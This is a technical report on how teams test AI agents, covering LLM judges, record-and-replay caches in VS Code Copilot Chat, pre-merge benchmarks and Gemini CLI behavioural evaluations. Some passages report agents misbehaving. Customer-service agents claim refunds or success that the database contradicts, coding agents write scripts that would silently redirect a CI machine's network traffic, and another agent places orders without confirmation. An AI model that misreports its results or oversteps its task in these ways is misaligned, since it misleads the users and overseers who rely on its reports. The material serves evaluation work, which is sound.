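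The faults were also crude. Each one disabled a layer's main function, which is much easier to detect than the small changes that mutation testing makes. The researchers deliberately put no faults in the pricing or safety code, so the experiment does not show whether the repricing cases would catch one.

An early version of the experiment produced false failures. The harness reused one running copy of the agent, so an order placed in one pass still existed in the next. Test cases that list orders therefore failed regardless of the fault. The researchers found this when they ran the suite twice with no fault and got different results. They now start a fresh copy for each pass.

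The researchers repeated the experiment with 16 new cases for Starbucks in Singapore to check that the results did not depend on one menu. Pass rates on the matching slices fell by 50 to 100 points, and for six of the seven faults no other slice moved. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had checked beforehand that the new cases failed under the matching faults, and a suite of 16 cases has few others that could fail. The overall pass rate fell by 6 to 38 points, much more than in the original suite, because each slice made up a larger share of the total. How much the overall rate masks a fault therefore depends on the size of the suite.

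### Speed

The 225 layer cases run in 2.39 seconds, including start-up time, with no model fees. The median live conversation with the same agent takes 73 seconds, about 30 times as long as the whole set, and one in twenty takes more than 192 seconds. Lumivate can therefore run the layer tests on every proposed change, while live evaluations are better suited to nightly runs and releases.

### Failures that the layer tests missed

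In one incident, engineers tightened the rule that stops the agent from placing an order without explicit confirmation, which it had occasionally done. After the change, in roughly half of the conversations during the affected period, the customer confirmed and the agent placed no order. The automated score from live evaluations barely changed, and people found the problem by reading transcripts.

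Zhang and colleagues locate the broken rule in the tool-routing layer, whose slice has no test cases. Listing the slice as uncovered warns engineers about the gap but cannot catch a fault there. They propose adding a test case that asserts that a confirmation leads to an order. That test would still not show whether the real model requests the order.

They also restored two real bugs from the agent's version history and reran the suite. One made the off-topic check reject questions about what the agent could do. The other made the agent lose track of an item the customer had picked from a list earlier in the conversation. Neither bug changed the result of any slice.

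The researchers present this as the harness working as designed, since it reports only on behaviour it tests. That reading is generous, because the off-topic slice has 11 cases and counts as covered, yet it still showed 100% with the bug in place. Listing empty slices reveals layers with no tests, but not gaps inside a tested layer.

The evidence that slices can locate faults therefore comes only from faults the researchers chose themselves. Other past bugs were unsuitable because engineers had written the test cases together with the fix. A fair trial would need bugs discovered after the slices were written, and the paper names this as the most important next step.

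Even a suite without gaps would detect changes rather than errors, because the baseline records what the agent did when the team locked it. Suppose the pricing code was leaving out a service charge, and an engineer copied its output into the expected total. Later runs would pass despite the error, and the gate would block an engineer who added the missing charge, because the corrected total would no longer match. The researchers therefore call the suite a "drift detector", and a person still has to decide whether the stored behaviour is right.

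### An LLM judge with no connection to the gate

Lumivate also runs live evaluations of the agent. A program generates conversations with five to nine customer messages each, the real model answers, and an LLM judge scores the transcript. A companion preprint, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), compares the automated results with human review of the full transcripts.

Reviewers identified nine recurring problems in one set of conversations, and the automated checks had caught two of them. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them.

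The judge gives a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can add a note about a suspected bug. It has no category for a wrong cart or a mishandled confirmation. Across 220 conversations, it wrote notes on 125, and 114 of these described a problem with the confirmation or the cart. The judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes led to a failed conversation, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or violated a fixed assertion.

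The result of 0 out of 23 therefore measures the gate and reveals little about how well the judge recognises defects. The missing connection was in ordinary code, so a programmatic test could have caught it by giving the gate a failing score and asserting that it blocked the conversation.

The researchers sorted the judge's notes by keyword and did not check them against human findings, so it is also unclear how many were correct. When two people independently reviewed a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge had written notes on 57% of the conversations in its set. Many of those notes could be false alarms, although the two sets may differ.

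Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories, connecting them to the gate and showing the judge how the cart changes from one message to the next. They have not yet tested these changes. The exact rates might not carry over to real customers because the program generates an unusually large share of complicated orders. Also, only one analyst reviewed the batch with 23 defects.

### How far judges agree with people

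Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Lumivate's two reviewers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%, but most conversations had no defect, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers had picked 15 and 9 conversations at random, both would have reported a defect in about 2% of the sample and neither in about 72%. Chance agreement is therefore 74%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

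Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a code-based check on whether agents' answers were supported by their tool results. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.09 because both classed most answers as unsupported.

Several 2026 benchmarks report much higher agreement between judges and people, often with detailed grading criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), the judge and a human agreed on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, reports 95.7% agreement on individual criteria and a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge grading notes for each task and found kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 on subgoals.

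In *iOSWorld* (2026), the judge's verdicts on whole phone tasks matched people's 89% of the time (kappa 0.77), and larger judge models did no better. In all four cases, the developers of a benchmark or evaluation method were checking their own judge.

Studies that compare many judges on the same runs are less encouraging. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked experts to label 1,302 runs by web agents and tested 12 judges against the labels. No judge exceeded 70% precision, the share of runs marked successful that were successful. The code graders supplied with the benchmarks reached 83.8% precision, but their recall was only 55.9%, so they identified just over half of the successful runs.

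Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current models from Anthropic and OpenAI as judges on 292 of these runs in November 2026. Precision ranged from 77% to 89%, and recall from 35% to 65%. Newer judges accept fewer failed runs, but they also reject many good ones. All of them did poorly at detecting unintended side effects, such as an unrequested purchase, although only 19 runs in the sample had any.

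The choice of model can make a judge stricter or more lenient. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judging methods on 931 phone-agent runs. A single method's accuracy varied by 6 to 11 percentage points depending on the model behind it. For 90.9% of runs, the best combination of method and model matched the labels that annotators had settled by discussion. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussion, which is a different measure, so the two figures don't show that the judge is better than people.

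An average over all runs can also hide a serious weakness. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that reported success when the database showed failure, for example by announcing a refund that did not exist. It measured how well judges separated these runs from real successes using AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. The best of five judge models reached 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

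A team that reviewed the 10% of runs this judge ranked most suspicious would find 13% of the false successes, barely more than by picking runs at random. A simple classifier trained on word patterns would find 72%, although half the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of service, and its accuracy dropped when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished the job. They were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

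Giving an LLM judge more information does not reliably help. In Advani's study, the best judge did no better when its prompt included the full task specification. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared judges with a programmatic check on tool calls. Two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the check less often when they could see the correct answer.

For subjective qualities, there may be no single right answer for the judge to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined judges of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes). For nearly half of the commit messages, the scores of six human raters differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers set a human standard by comparing each rater with the median of the others. The best judges from earlier studies fell below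 this standard overall, and three newer models did not consistently do better.

### Calibrating a judge

Teams calibrate an LLM judge on a sample of runs that people have labelled. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to LLM judges. Descript's product team defines the criteria, and people periodically check the judges' verdicts. Anthropic also advises writing tasks clearly enough that two experts would independently give the same verdict, since vague criteria make a judge inconsistent.

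The labelled sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's overall score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating two rates from it: q₁, the share of good runs that the judge passes, and q₀, the share of bad runs that it fails. If the true success rate is θ, the judge will pass a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of all runs. Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

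θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of the ordering agent's conversations. In the labelled sample, it passed 95% of the good conversations and failed 12 of the 20 bad ones, so q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.60. The corrected success rate is 0.40/0.55, or 73%.

That figure is uncertain. If the judge had failed 10 of the 20 bad conversations, the corrected rate would be 67%, and if it had failed 14, the rate would be 77%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also found that corrected scores can become unstable when the labelled sample is small. Teams therefore need to report a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in q₁ and q₀. They also need to recalibrate when they change the judge's model, because a stricter or more lenient judge would change the score even if the agent stayed the same.

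The formula doesn't work for a gate like Lumivate's, which passed all 100 conversations in the batch, good or bad. As a result, p and q₁ are both 1 and q₀ is 0, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Only human review can show how many of the conversations went wrong.

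## Recorded model replies and pre-merge benchmarks in VS Code

A team can record a model's real replies once and reuse them in later tests instead of scripting replies. The developers of GitHub Copilot Chat, the AI assistant in Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), built a large test suite based on such recordings. They also run live benchmarks on some changes to the agent before accepting them.

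VS Code (2025) announced in May that it would publish the assistant's code, and warned that the randomness of language models makes prompt changes especially hard to test. It also promised to publish its test tools so that outside contributors could get their changes to pass. It published the code at the end of June. Willison (2025), in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat*, called the store of recorded model replies the "neatest trick" in the test suite because it makes the tests repeatable even though the model's output varies.

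### Unit, integration and simulation tests

*Contributing to GitHub Copilot Chat*, the repository's contributor guide, describes three kinds of test. Unit tests run in Node.js, software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Integration tests run inside the editor. Simulation tests send prompts to a real model through the Copilot service, and each runs ten times.

The results of all the simulation runs go into a baseline file. The model's replies go into a cache, which later tests can read instead of calling the model again. The team keeps both in the code repository.

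A simulation test is therefore a live evaluation the first time it runs and a programmatic test afterwards. Replaying it is quick and always gives the same result, but the team learns nothing new about the model, because ten recorded runs replayed a hundred times are still only ten trials.

### How record and replay works

Suppose a test requires the agent to correct a misspelt greeting in a file. In a typical run, the harness makes three requests to the model. The first contains the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message, and the model replies with a call to the file-reading tool. The second adds the file's contents, and the model replies with a call to the edit tool. The third adds the edit tool's confirmation, and the model replies that the greeting is fixed.

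A small piece of code sits between the harness and the model. In simplified form (this is a sketch, not Copilot Chat's own code), it looks like this:

```python
def ask(request, run_number):
    key = make_hash(request, run_number)
    if key in cache:
        return cache[key]
    if replay_only:
        raise MissingRecording(request)
    cache[key] = model.ask(request)
    return cache[key]
```

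A hash is a short string computed from a longer text. The same request always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. The key includes the run number because otherwise all ten runs would receive the first run's reply.

The test then goes through these stages:

1. A developer runs the new test. The cache is empty, so every request goes to the model and the team pays for the replies.
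2. The code stores each reply under its key. Three requests in each of ten runs make 30 recordings.
3. The developer submits the recordings and the updated baseline in a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the project.
4. The automatic checks run the test again in replay-only mode. The harness builds the first request, receives the stored reply, runs the file-reading tool and builds the second request from its output.
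5. If a request has no stored reply, the pull request fails.

Only members of the VS Code team may add recordings. If an outside contributor submits some, the pull request fails, and a team member has to delete them and record the replies again. The guide gives no reason, but a contributor who could submit recordings could also edit a reply to make a failing test pass. The promise of May 2025 is therefore only partly kept, because an outside contributor whose change alters a prompt needs the team's help to pass the tests.

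Before the release, the team kept the cache on a database server. The developer kieferrm explains in *Open-source AI functionality provided by the Copilot Chat extension*, a planning note for the release, that even read-only public access would have required a new production service. Keeping the recordings in the repository avoids this.

A pull request also fails if the results differ from the baseline and the developer has not submitted an updated baseline. Suppose a new prompt takes a test from nine successes in ten runs to seven. The developer can accept the lower figure with one command, and the check then passes, but reviewers can see the drop. They have to allow for chance, because two sets of ten runs by an unchanged agent with an 80% success rate differ by two or more successes about 39% of the time.

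### Which changes break a recording

A recording remains usable as long as the harness sends the same request. The table shows what would happen to the greeting test after each of six changes, assuming the key covers the whole request and a missing recording stops the run.

| Change | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer speeds up the file-reading tool; output unchanged | Found | Found | Found |
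| File-reading tool now adds line numbers to its output | Found | Missing | Not reached |
| Developer adds a sentence to the instructions | Missing | Not reached | Not reached |
| Developer rewrites the edit tool's description | Missing | Not reached | Not reached |
| Team switches to a model with a different name | Missing | Not reached | Not reached |
| Provider updates the model under the same name | Found | Found | Found |

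Replay works best for the first change. The developer can check within seconds and for free that the new code still turns the recorded replies into the right edit. Replay can also expose a faulty edit tool that reports success but writes to the wrong file. All three requests would match their recordings, but a check on the file's contents would fail.

When a tool's output changes, a missing recording shows that the model would receive different input, but not whether the difference is a bug. Suppose the file-reading tool starts to cut off the last line of every file. The request containing the tool's output no longer matches its recording, so the developer records new replies. A capable model might notice the missing line and read the file another way, and the test would pass despite the bug. Developers therefore need to read what changed in a request before they record it again.

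According to kieferrm, the team wants to call the model only for changed prompts and use stored replies for the rest. An edit affecting one test like the greeting test would then require 30 live replies, while adding a sentence to instructions shared by 200 such tests would require 6,000.

A prompt can also change when nobody has edited its text. Copilot Chat assembles prompts from parts with different priorities and drops the lowest-priority parts when the prompt is too long for the space available. Lengthening an important instruction can therefore make Copilot Chat drop another part of the prompt in a long conversation. Tool descriptions are in a different file from the tools' code, but they are part of the model's input, so changing one affects every request that offers that tool.

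Switching models changes the requests as well as the replies, because the harness adapts to each model. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) gives several examples. Claude and GPT models use different tools to edit files. Gemini models need reminders to call tools instead of describing the calls, and they break if the history contains an unmatched tool call. Even two versions of Claude get different instructions. Recordings from one model therefore leave part of the code for the others untested.

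The last row of the table describes the most dangerous case. If a provider updates a model without renaming it, the harness sends the same requests, the test finds all its recordings, and everything passes, even though the real agent may now behave differently. Replay cannot detect this because nothing in the repository has changed.

### Exact and loose matching

The table applies only if the key covers everything that could affect the reply, which is not the case in some tools. Bernstein's *Deterministic replay* describes a replay system whose key originally contained only the model and the prompt, so a test at temperature zero would have received a reply recorded at temperature 0.7. The developers have since added the provider, the temperature and the limit on reply length to the key, which made all the older recordings unusable.

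The *Record-Replay System* documentation for OGX, an open-source framework for AI applications, favours very strict matching. The key used to look up a recorded reply includes every parameter of the request, so an extra line break or a temperature of 0.7000001 counts as a different request. The developers argue that looser matching hides bugs, because a test could receive a reply recorded for a different request.

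Exact matching fails when part of a request is random. OpenAI's service gives each tool call a random identifier, and the harness includes that identifier in its next request. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) explains that cagent, the company's tool for running agents, standardises these identifiers before it compares requests. Dates and temporary folder names can cause the same problem. Developers have to remove such details without removing anything that could change the model's reply.

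### What replay cannot catch

*Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026) gives the example of an updated agent that searches the web whenever a user says hello. Tests with scripted replies would miss this behavior. Recorded replies are more realistic, but tests that use them would also miss it if the model changed and the request stayed the same.

The payments company Block, which develops an agent called goose, accepts that limitation. Block's *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents* describes recording the model and the external tools the agent uses. The tests compare the sequence of tool calls with the expected one and ignore the exact wording. A recorded session will not reflect improvements in the model, but Block wants to test how its own code handles "some reasonable model output", and an old reply is good enough for that.

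Docker recommends recording again when an agent's instructions change significantly. It also suggests recording one expensive run and then trying a hundred versions of the agent's configuration against it. This can show whether each version starts and whether the code can process the recorded replies, but not which instructions work best, because the model generated those replies from the original instructions.

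Some tools warn developers about old recordings. Evalcraft's *Check Stale* describes a check that compares each recording's model with a list of the models a team currently uses, and blocks the change if the model is missing from the list. A changed prompt produces only a warning, and a recording older than a set limit (30 days by default) produces only a notice. The documentation mentions that providers update models silently. Comparing names cannot detect these updates, so only the age notice might prompt a team to check for them.

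Reenact, another testing tool, combines replay with live runs. It runs the current code against the recordings and lists every difference in what the agent sends. It can then run only the affected tests with the real model. During replay, the agent's tools that change things, such as one that posts a reply to a customer, do not run again. Like Copilot Chat's cache, replay saves money but misses changes on the provider's side.

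### Recordings in the main VS Code repository

VS Code has since moved Copilot Chat's code into the editor's main repository. It is unclear whether the team still runs the original simulation tests on every change there. The team does run a newer set of record-and-replay tests, but they cover a different part of the system.

According to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, new Copilot sessions now use a harness that VS Code shares with other Copilot products. The harness runs in the Agent Host, which VS Code's *Agent Host architecture* describes as the process that runs agent harnesses and manages their sessions separately from the user's window, so a session can continue in the background.

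VS Code's *Agent host end-to-end tests* sets out the rules for the newer tests. These tests run the real server and the real software of each agent provider (Claude, Copilot and Codex), and replace only the traffic to and from the model. By default, they replay recorded traffic, which needs no account or network connection. A request without a recording counts as an error. Developers make recordings deliberately, using their own credentials, and must never edit them by hand. If a recording contains private or unstable data, they must correct the code that filters the data and record again.

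Under the rules, prompts should be trivial and only read files, in temporary folders. The tests are thus designed to check whether messages, tool calls and sessions pass correctly between the parts of the system, and they reveal little about how well an agent programs. Developers can also use them to check an update to a provider's software by running the old and new versions against the same recorded replies and attributing any difference to the software.

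Every new replay test must pass in Microsoft's build system before the team merges it, and developers must list any test they disable, along with a command that reproduces the problem. VS Code's *Running Integration Tests* shows that the replay tests run automatically on Linux, Windows and macOS, separately from the ordinary integration tests.

### VSC-Bench

The VS Code team uses live evaluations to test the model's own behaviour. Kasper wrote in May 2026 that the team still runs public benchmarks but no longer considers them sufficient, partly because models can sometimes reproduce the answers to SWE-bench Verified from memory, and partly because public tasks resemble isolated puzzles more than everyday work in an editor. Programmers also ask agents to start new projects, restructure code across many files and operate a browser.

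VSC-Bench, the team's own benchmark, has tasks that cover conversations with several user messages, VS Code extensions, MCP tools, work in the terminal and browser, and programming in languages such as TypeScript, Python and C++. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts with the same files and software every time. A harness launches VS Code in the container, opens a project and sends the agent one or more prompts. The agent uses the real model and the editor's tools, and the harness then evaluates the result.

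The evaluation also covers how the agent used the editor, terminal and other tools. The team measures whether the solution is correct, how much work the agent did, how many tokens it used and how long it took. A model that solves a few more tasks may still be a poor default if it makes users wait much longer.

Kasper reports one set of results from 40 runs across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers or acts. Runs at "xhigh" used more tokens than runs at "high" but solved slightly fewer tasks. Kasper suggests that xhigh may be past the point where extra reasoning improves the outcome.

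The evidence for a real drop in quality is weak. If the team divided the 40 runs evenly, each combination had five. If VSC-Bench is as noisy as SWE-bench Verified was in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of nearly 1 percentage point, so a slight gap could be chance. Even if xhigh solves about as many tasks as high, its extra tokens are a reason to prefer high as the default. The result applies only to these tasks, and harder ones might benefit from more reasoning.

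Model providers often give the team access to unreleased models so that it can adapt the prompts and tools and run these evaluations before launch. After launch, the team compares versions on groups of real users and monitors overall usage. GitHub also compares Copilot's harness with the model provider's own, using the same model and task. It equalises the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), reasoning effort and available tools, so that any remaining differences are more likely to come from the harness.

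### Benchmarks before a merge

The team also benchmarks changes to the harness. Kasper writes that if a pull request touches a core tool, the instructions or anything else that could alter the agent's behaviour, the team wants benchmark results before merging it. Adding the label `~requires-eval-assessment` starts an automatic process:

1. **Build.** Microsoft's build system compiles the editor as it would be after the merge, and tries once more if the build fails.
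2. **Publish.** A second program packages this version as a test agent, with the identifier of the exact code change in its version number.
3. **Request.** The system opens an issue in evald, GitHub's repository for model evaluations, that names this test agent.
4. **Benchmark and report.** evald runs the benchmark and writes an analysis, and another program posts a link to it on the original pull request.

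The exact version number matters because a developer may keep editing the pull request while the benchmark runs. Reviewers can see which version the results describe and ask for another run if the code has since changed. One sample report includes a comparison of individual tasks, terminal records and a proposed fix, which give reviewers more information than a single score would.

The analysis stays private, and the public pull request receives only the link. An outside contributor may therefore see that an evaluation ran but be unable to read why the change did badly. Kasper doesn't mention a minimum score for merging. As he describes the process, reviewers consider the evaluation when deciding whether to merge, whereas a missing recording in the simulation tests automatically fails the pull request.

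The process also depends on someone adding the label. A reviewer will probably think of it for a rewritten prompt, but may overlook a small change to a tool's output that the model then reads on every turn. Replay could help, because a missing recording means that the model would receive new input. Reenact uses missing recordings to choose which tests to run live, but Kasper does not describe VS Code doing so.

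Block considers live model tests too expensive, slow and unreliable to run on every pull request, so it leaves them out of its automatic checks. Its developers instead start benchmarks by hand, run each one several times and check whether the success rate has fallen. VS Code's label is a compromise between this and benchmarking every change, since live benchmarks run automatically, but only on changes that someone has labeled.

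## Google's checks on single actions by coding agents

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe teams that see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why. They recommend adding behavioural evaluations, which send a short prompt to the live agent and use code to check one observable action. For example, the code might check whether the agent asked a question when the request was vague, or ran the validator after it changed a build file.

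### A test of one tool call

Their worked example is about the weather. An agent that answers from memory can only guess today's weather, so the test checks that it searched the web. In simplified form:

```python
def test_weather_search():
    reply = live_agent.ask("What is the weather in Mountain View today?")
    used = [call.name for call in reply.tool_calls]
    assert "search_web" in used
```

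The function sends the question to the real model, lists the tools the agent called, and fails if web search is not among them.

Mullen and Gunderman call these checks "fast, deterministic, unit-style", but only the last two lines are deterministic. The model may search in one run and answer from memory in the next. In a guide for the software company Red Hat, Donheiser also calls behavioural tests deterministic, but explains that this applies to the assertions once the results are in. A behavioural evaluation is therefore a live evaluation with a code grader, and it needs repeated trials, as all live evaluations do.

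The developers check whether the agent searches because the right answer changes from hour to hour, so they cannot store it. However, the test passes an agent that searches for the wrong city or ignores the results, and it fails one that uses another tool to get the forecast directly from a weather service.

Short prompts make these tests much faster to run than benchmark tasks. According to a comment in the post, a local suite runs in under five seconds, which is plausible only if it has a few very short prompts.

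Mullen and Gunderman also suggest letting a model rewrite the agent's instructions until a failing test passes, and using the other tests to catch new faults. A single pass is a poor reason to stop, because an agent that takes the right action 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if none of the rewrites helps.

Teams disagree about when to start writing such tests. Mullen and Gunderman wait until the agent is good enough to help develop its own code. Anthropic advises starting earlier, with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because a team that waits has to work out afterwards what was supposed to count as success. One reason to wait, according to Red Hat's guide, is that expected tool calls go out of date faster than they add value if developers add tools every week.

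### How Gemini CLI sorts its tests

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, has a suite of behavioural evaluations in its repository. The project's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* requires every test to be labelled `ALWAYS_PASSES`, `USUALLY_PASSES` or `USUALLY_FAILS`. A developer who adds a test runs it at least three times and normally labels it `USUALLY_PASSES`. Developers promote it to `ALWAYS_PASSES` once nightly runs show that it is stable. Three runs alone would be weak evidence that a test is stable, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time passes all three about half the time.

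Only tests labeled `ALWAYS_PASSES` can block a pull request. jerop's *test(evals): mark all save_memory evals as USUALLY_PASSES due to unreliability* (February 2026) demoted all the tests of the agent's memory-saving tool. Those tests had been holding up a change to how the agent plans its work. Mullen (NTaylorMullen) had already demoted a test of how the agent handles errors that existed before it started. He wanted to keep noise out of the automatic checks but still track the result.

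Demoting a test also removes the protection it provided. A failure can mean that the test is unreliable or that the agent has become worse, and only repeated runs of the old and new versions can show which. jerop's pull request gives no pass rates, so it is unclear how unreliable the memory tests were.

*ci(evals): only run evals in CI if prompts or tools changed* (gundermanc, 2026) explains that failing evaluations blocked the project's automatic checks one morning in March. Gunderman, who uses the gundermanc account, temporarily removed the block, then found and fixed the regression in the agent that had caused the failure. He made the evaluations compulsory again, but only for pull requests that change prompts or tools, so that a future failure would disrupt fewer people. He also noted that the checks would still miss a change that breaks a `USUALLY_PASSES` test.

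The evaluations also cost money. In April, *Alisa/approve button* (alisa-alisa, 2026) required a maintainer's approval before they run. A program detects changes that could affect the agent's behaviour and posts a link, and the evaluations start once a maintainer approves them. Outside contributors' changes can go through the same process. The detection program comes from the project's main branch, so a malicious pull request cannot alter it. Unlike in VS Code, nobody has to remember to add a label.

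### The arithmetic of a noisy gate

Suppose a suite has 50 tests, and a healthy agent passes each of them 98% of the time. If the trials are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

A gate that requires every test to pass would therefore block a healthy agent in 64% of runs. Developers would soon ignore it or switch it off.

The usual remedy is to retry a failed test once. A test then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.02², or 0.0004. The chance that all 50 tests pass rises to 0.9996^50, or about 98%.

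However, the retry makes real regressions harder to detect. If a change reduces a behaviour's success rate from 98% to 80%, its test passes 80% of the time on a single run but 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²) with a retry. The retry changes the measure from success on one attempt to success on at least one of two (pass@2), although users may get only one attempt.

Some teams run each test several times and set a minimum number of passes. Red Hat's guide describes eight runs with a threshold of 85%, so at least seven must succeed. It calls this pass@k, although that term usually means at least one success. Chromium's *Prompt Evaluation*, a guide to testing agents on the code of Google's open-source browser, gives an example in which five of ten runs must pass. The table compares these rules with a stricter one that uses 30 runs, assuming that all runs are independent.

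| Rule for each test | Test passes at 98% success | Test passes at 80% success | All 50 tests pass at 98% | Trials for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 98% | 80% | 36% | 50 |
| One run, one retry after a failure | 99.96% | 96% | 98% | About 51 |
| At least 7 of 8 | 99% | 50% | 59% | 400 |
| At least 5 of 10 | Nearly 100% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 500 |
| At least 27 of 30 | 99.7% | 12% | 86% | 1,500 |

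The Chromium example uses ten times as many trials as a single run, yet it would almost never detect a fall to 80%, though it could detect a much larger one. The 30-run rule misses the fall to 80% only 12% of the time, but it takes 1,500 live trials, which few teams would pay for on every pull request.

Mullen and Gunderman recommend running the tests in batches and tracking pass rates over time instead of blocking pull requests on single runs. This is looser than the rule Gunderman set for Gemini CLI in March, which let one failing `ALWAYS_PASSES` test block a change to a prompt. Both approaches can be used together if the tests that block changes pass nearly every time. If each test has a 99.9% success rate, all 50 tests pass in 95% of runs.

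Batches take longer to reveal a problem. When *fix(evals): remove tool restrictions and add compile-time guards* (SandyTao520, 2026) checked some revised tests, the nightly workflow ran each file three times on each of six models. At that rate, 30 trials on one model take ten nights, and by then developers may have merged many other changes. Combining the six models gives 36 trials in two nights but can hide a fault that affects only one of them.

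Teams need a pass rate for each test as well as an overall rate. gundermanc's *feat(evals): add overall pass rate row to eval nightly summary table* (2026) made it easier to compare whole nightly runs. But in a suite of 50 tests, a fall from 98% to 80% on one test lowers the overall rate by only 0.36 percentage points. Lumivate's engineers observed this masking, and random variation makes it worse.

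### Checking steps or checking outcomes

Anthropic's guide generally recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. Mullen and Gunderman also recommend checking the result for complex tasks, for example with an LLM judge. For simple tasks with one best solution, they favour a strict check that the agent took a particular step.

So the disagreement is mainly about simple tasks, and even there Anthropic sometimes checks steps. Its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, can read a page's text or take a screenshot. Reading the text is more efficient for summarising a Wikipedia article, while screenshots use fewer tokens when the agent is shopping for a laptop case on Amazon. Anthropic wrote evaluations that check whether the agent picks the right method. An outcome check would miss a wrong choice if both methods led to the same result.

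Checking a single action makes sense when the action itself matters. A developer may want to forbid raw shell commands where a safer tool exists, even if a particular command did no harm. Gemini CLI's guide also gives the example of an agent saving time by reading several files with one call instead of several.

These checks are also useful when an outcome could be right by luck. An agent that always says Mountain View is sunny would pass a check on its answer on most summer days, but the search test would show that it was guessing.

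Outcome checks are better when several routes are equally good. For an agent repairing a login page, it hardly matters whether it finds the fault with a text search or by opening the files one by one. A strict check on its steps would fail some good repairs, and new models might take routes that nobody anticipated when writing the test. Even on a simple task, developers can avoid some false failures by checking that a call occurred without requiring it at a particular point in the sequence, as the weather test does.

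A coding agent can take a bad step and still produce a good outcome. In November 2026, Microsoft described five runs in which coding agents produced working scripts and the scores showed no problems. The transcripts showed that in every run the agent had read a DLL, a compiled program library, as raw bytes to find plugin names. Three of the scripts would also have silently redirected the network traffic of the machine that runs automatic checks. A step check could have caught these problems only if someone had anticipated them, so teams also need to read transcripts.

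### Tests in which the agent should not act

If every test in a suite requires a web search, an agent that searches before every reply scores 100%. A developer who adjusts the agent's prompt to raise that score may produce such an agent. The suite therefore also needs tests in which the agent should not search.

Anthropic encountered this problem when it built web search for Claude.ai, its chat service. The team wrote tests with questions that need a search, such as those about the weather, and tests with questions that the model can answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?" Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

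Suppose a suite has 40 questions that need a search and 40 that don't. An agent that always searches scores 50%. The two halves need separate scores because agents with different faults can have the same average. An agent that makes every necessary search but also searches for half the questions that don't need it scores 75%, and wastes time and money. An agent that never searches needlessly but misses half the searches it needs also scores 75%, and gives out-of-date answers.

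Red Hat's guide has a similar test for its imagined agent that searches the web every time a user greets it. The test sends "Hello" to the live agent, uses an empty list of expected tools, and fails if the agent calls any tool.

An agent that does nothing would pass such tests. Red Hat's greeting test also has an empty list of words to look for in the reply, so an agent that returned a blank message would pass both checks. Gemini CLI requires every behavioural evaluation to check for at least one tool call. The guide doesn't explain why, but the rule excludes tests that an agent that does nothing would pass. Taken literally, it also excludes the greeting test. Developers can satisfy the rule by choosing a task in which the agent should use one tool but not another.

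A test of which tool an agent chooses is also unrealistic if the agent has few tools to choose from. SandyTao520 found that some of Gemini CLI's memory tests offered the agent only the memory-saving tool, though the agent has the full set in real use. He removed these restrictions and made the code reject any test that brings them back. All 11 memory tests, which jerop had demoted a month earlier, then passed three times in a row on SandyTao520's machine. If the tests are equally reliable, these 33 passes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

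### Microsoft's experiments with tool output

The text that tools return can change an agent's behaviour as much as its instructions can. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) reports experiments on an agent that had to upgrade projects built with the SharePoint Framework, a set of tools for extending Microsoft's SharePoint sites. The online release notes included a tip to use a command-line program that can help with the upgrade. The agent read the page but ignored the tip in every run.

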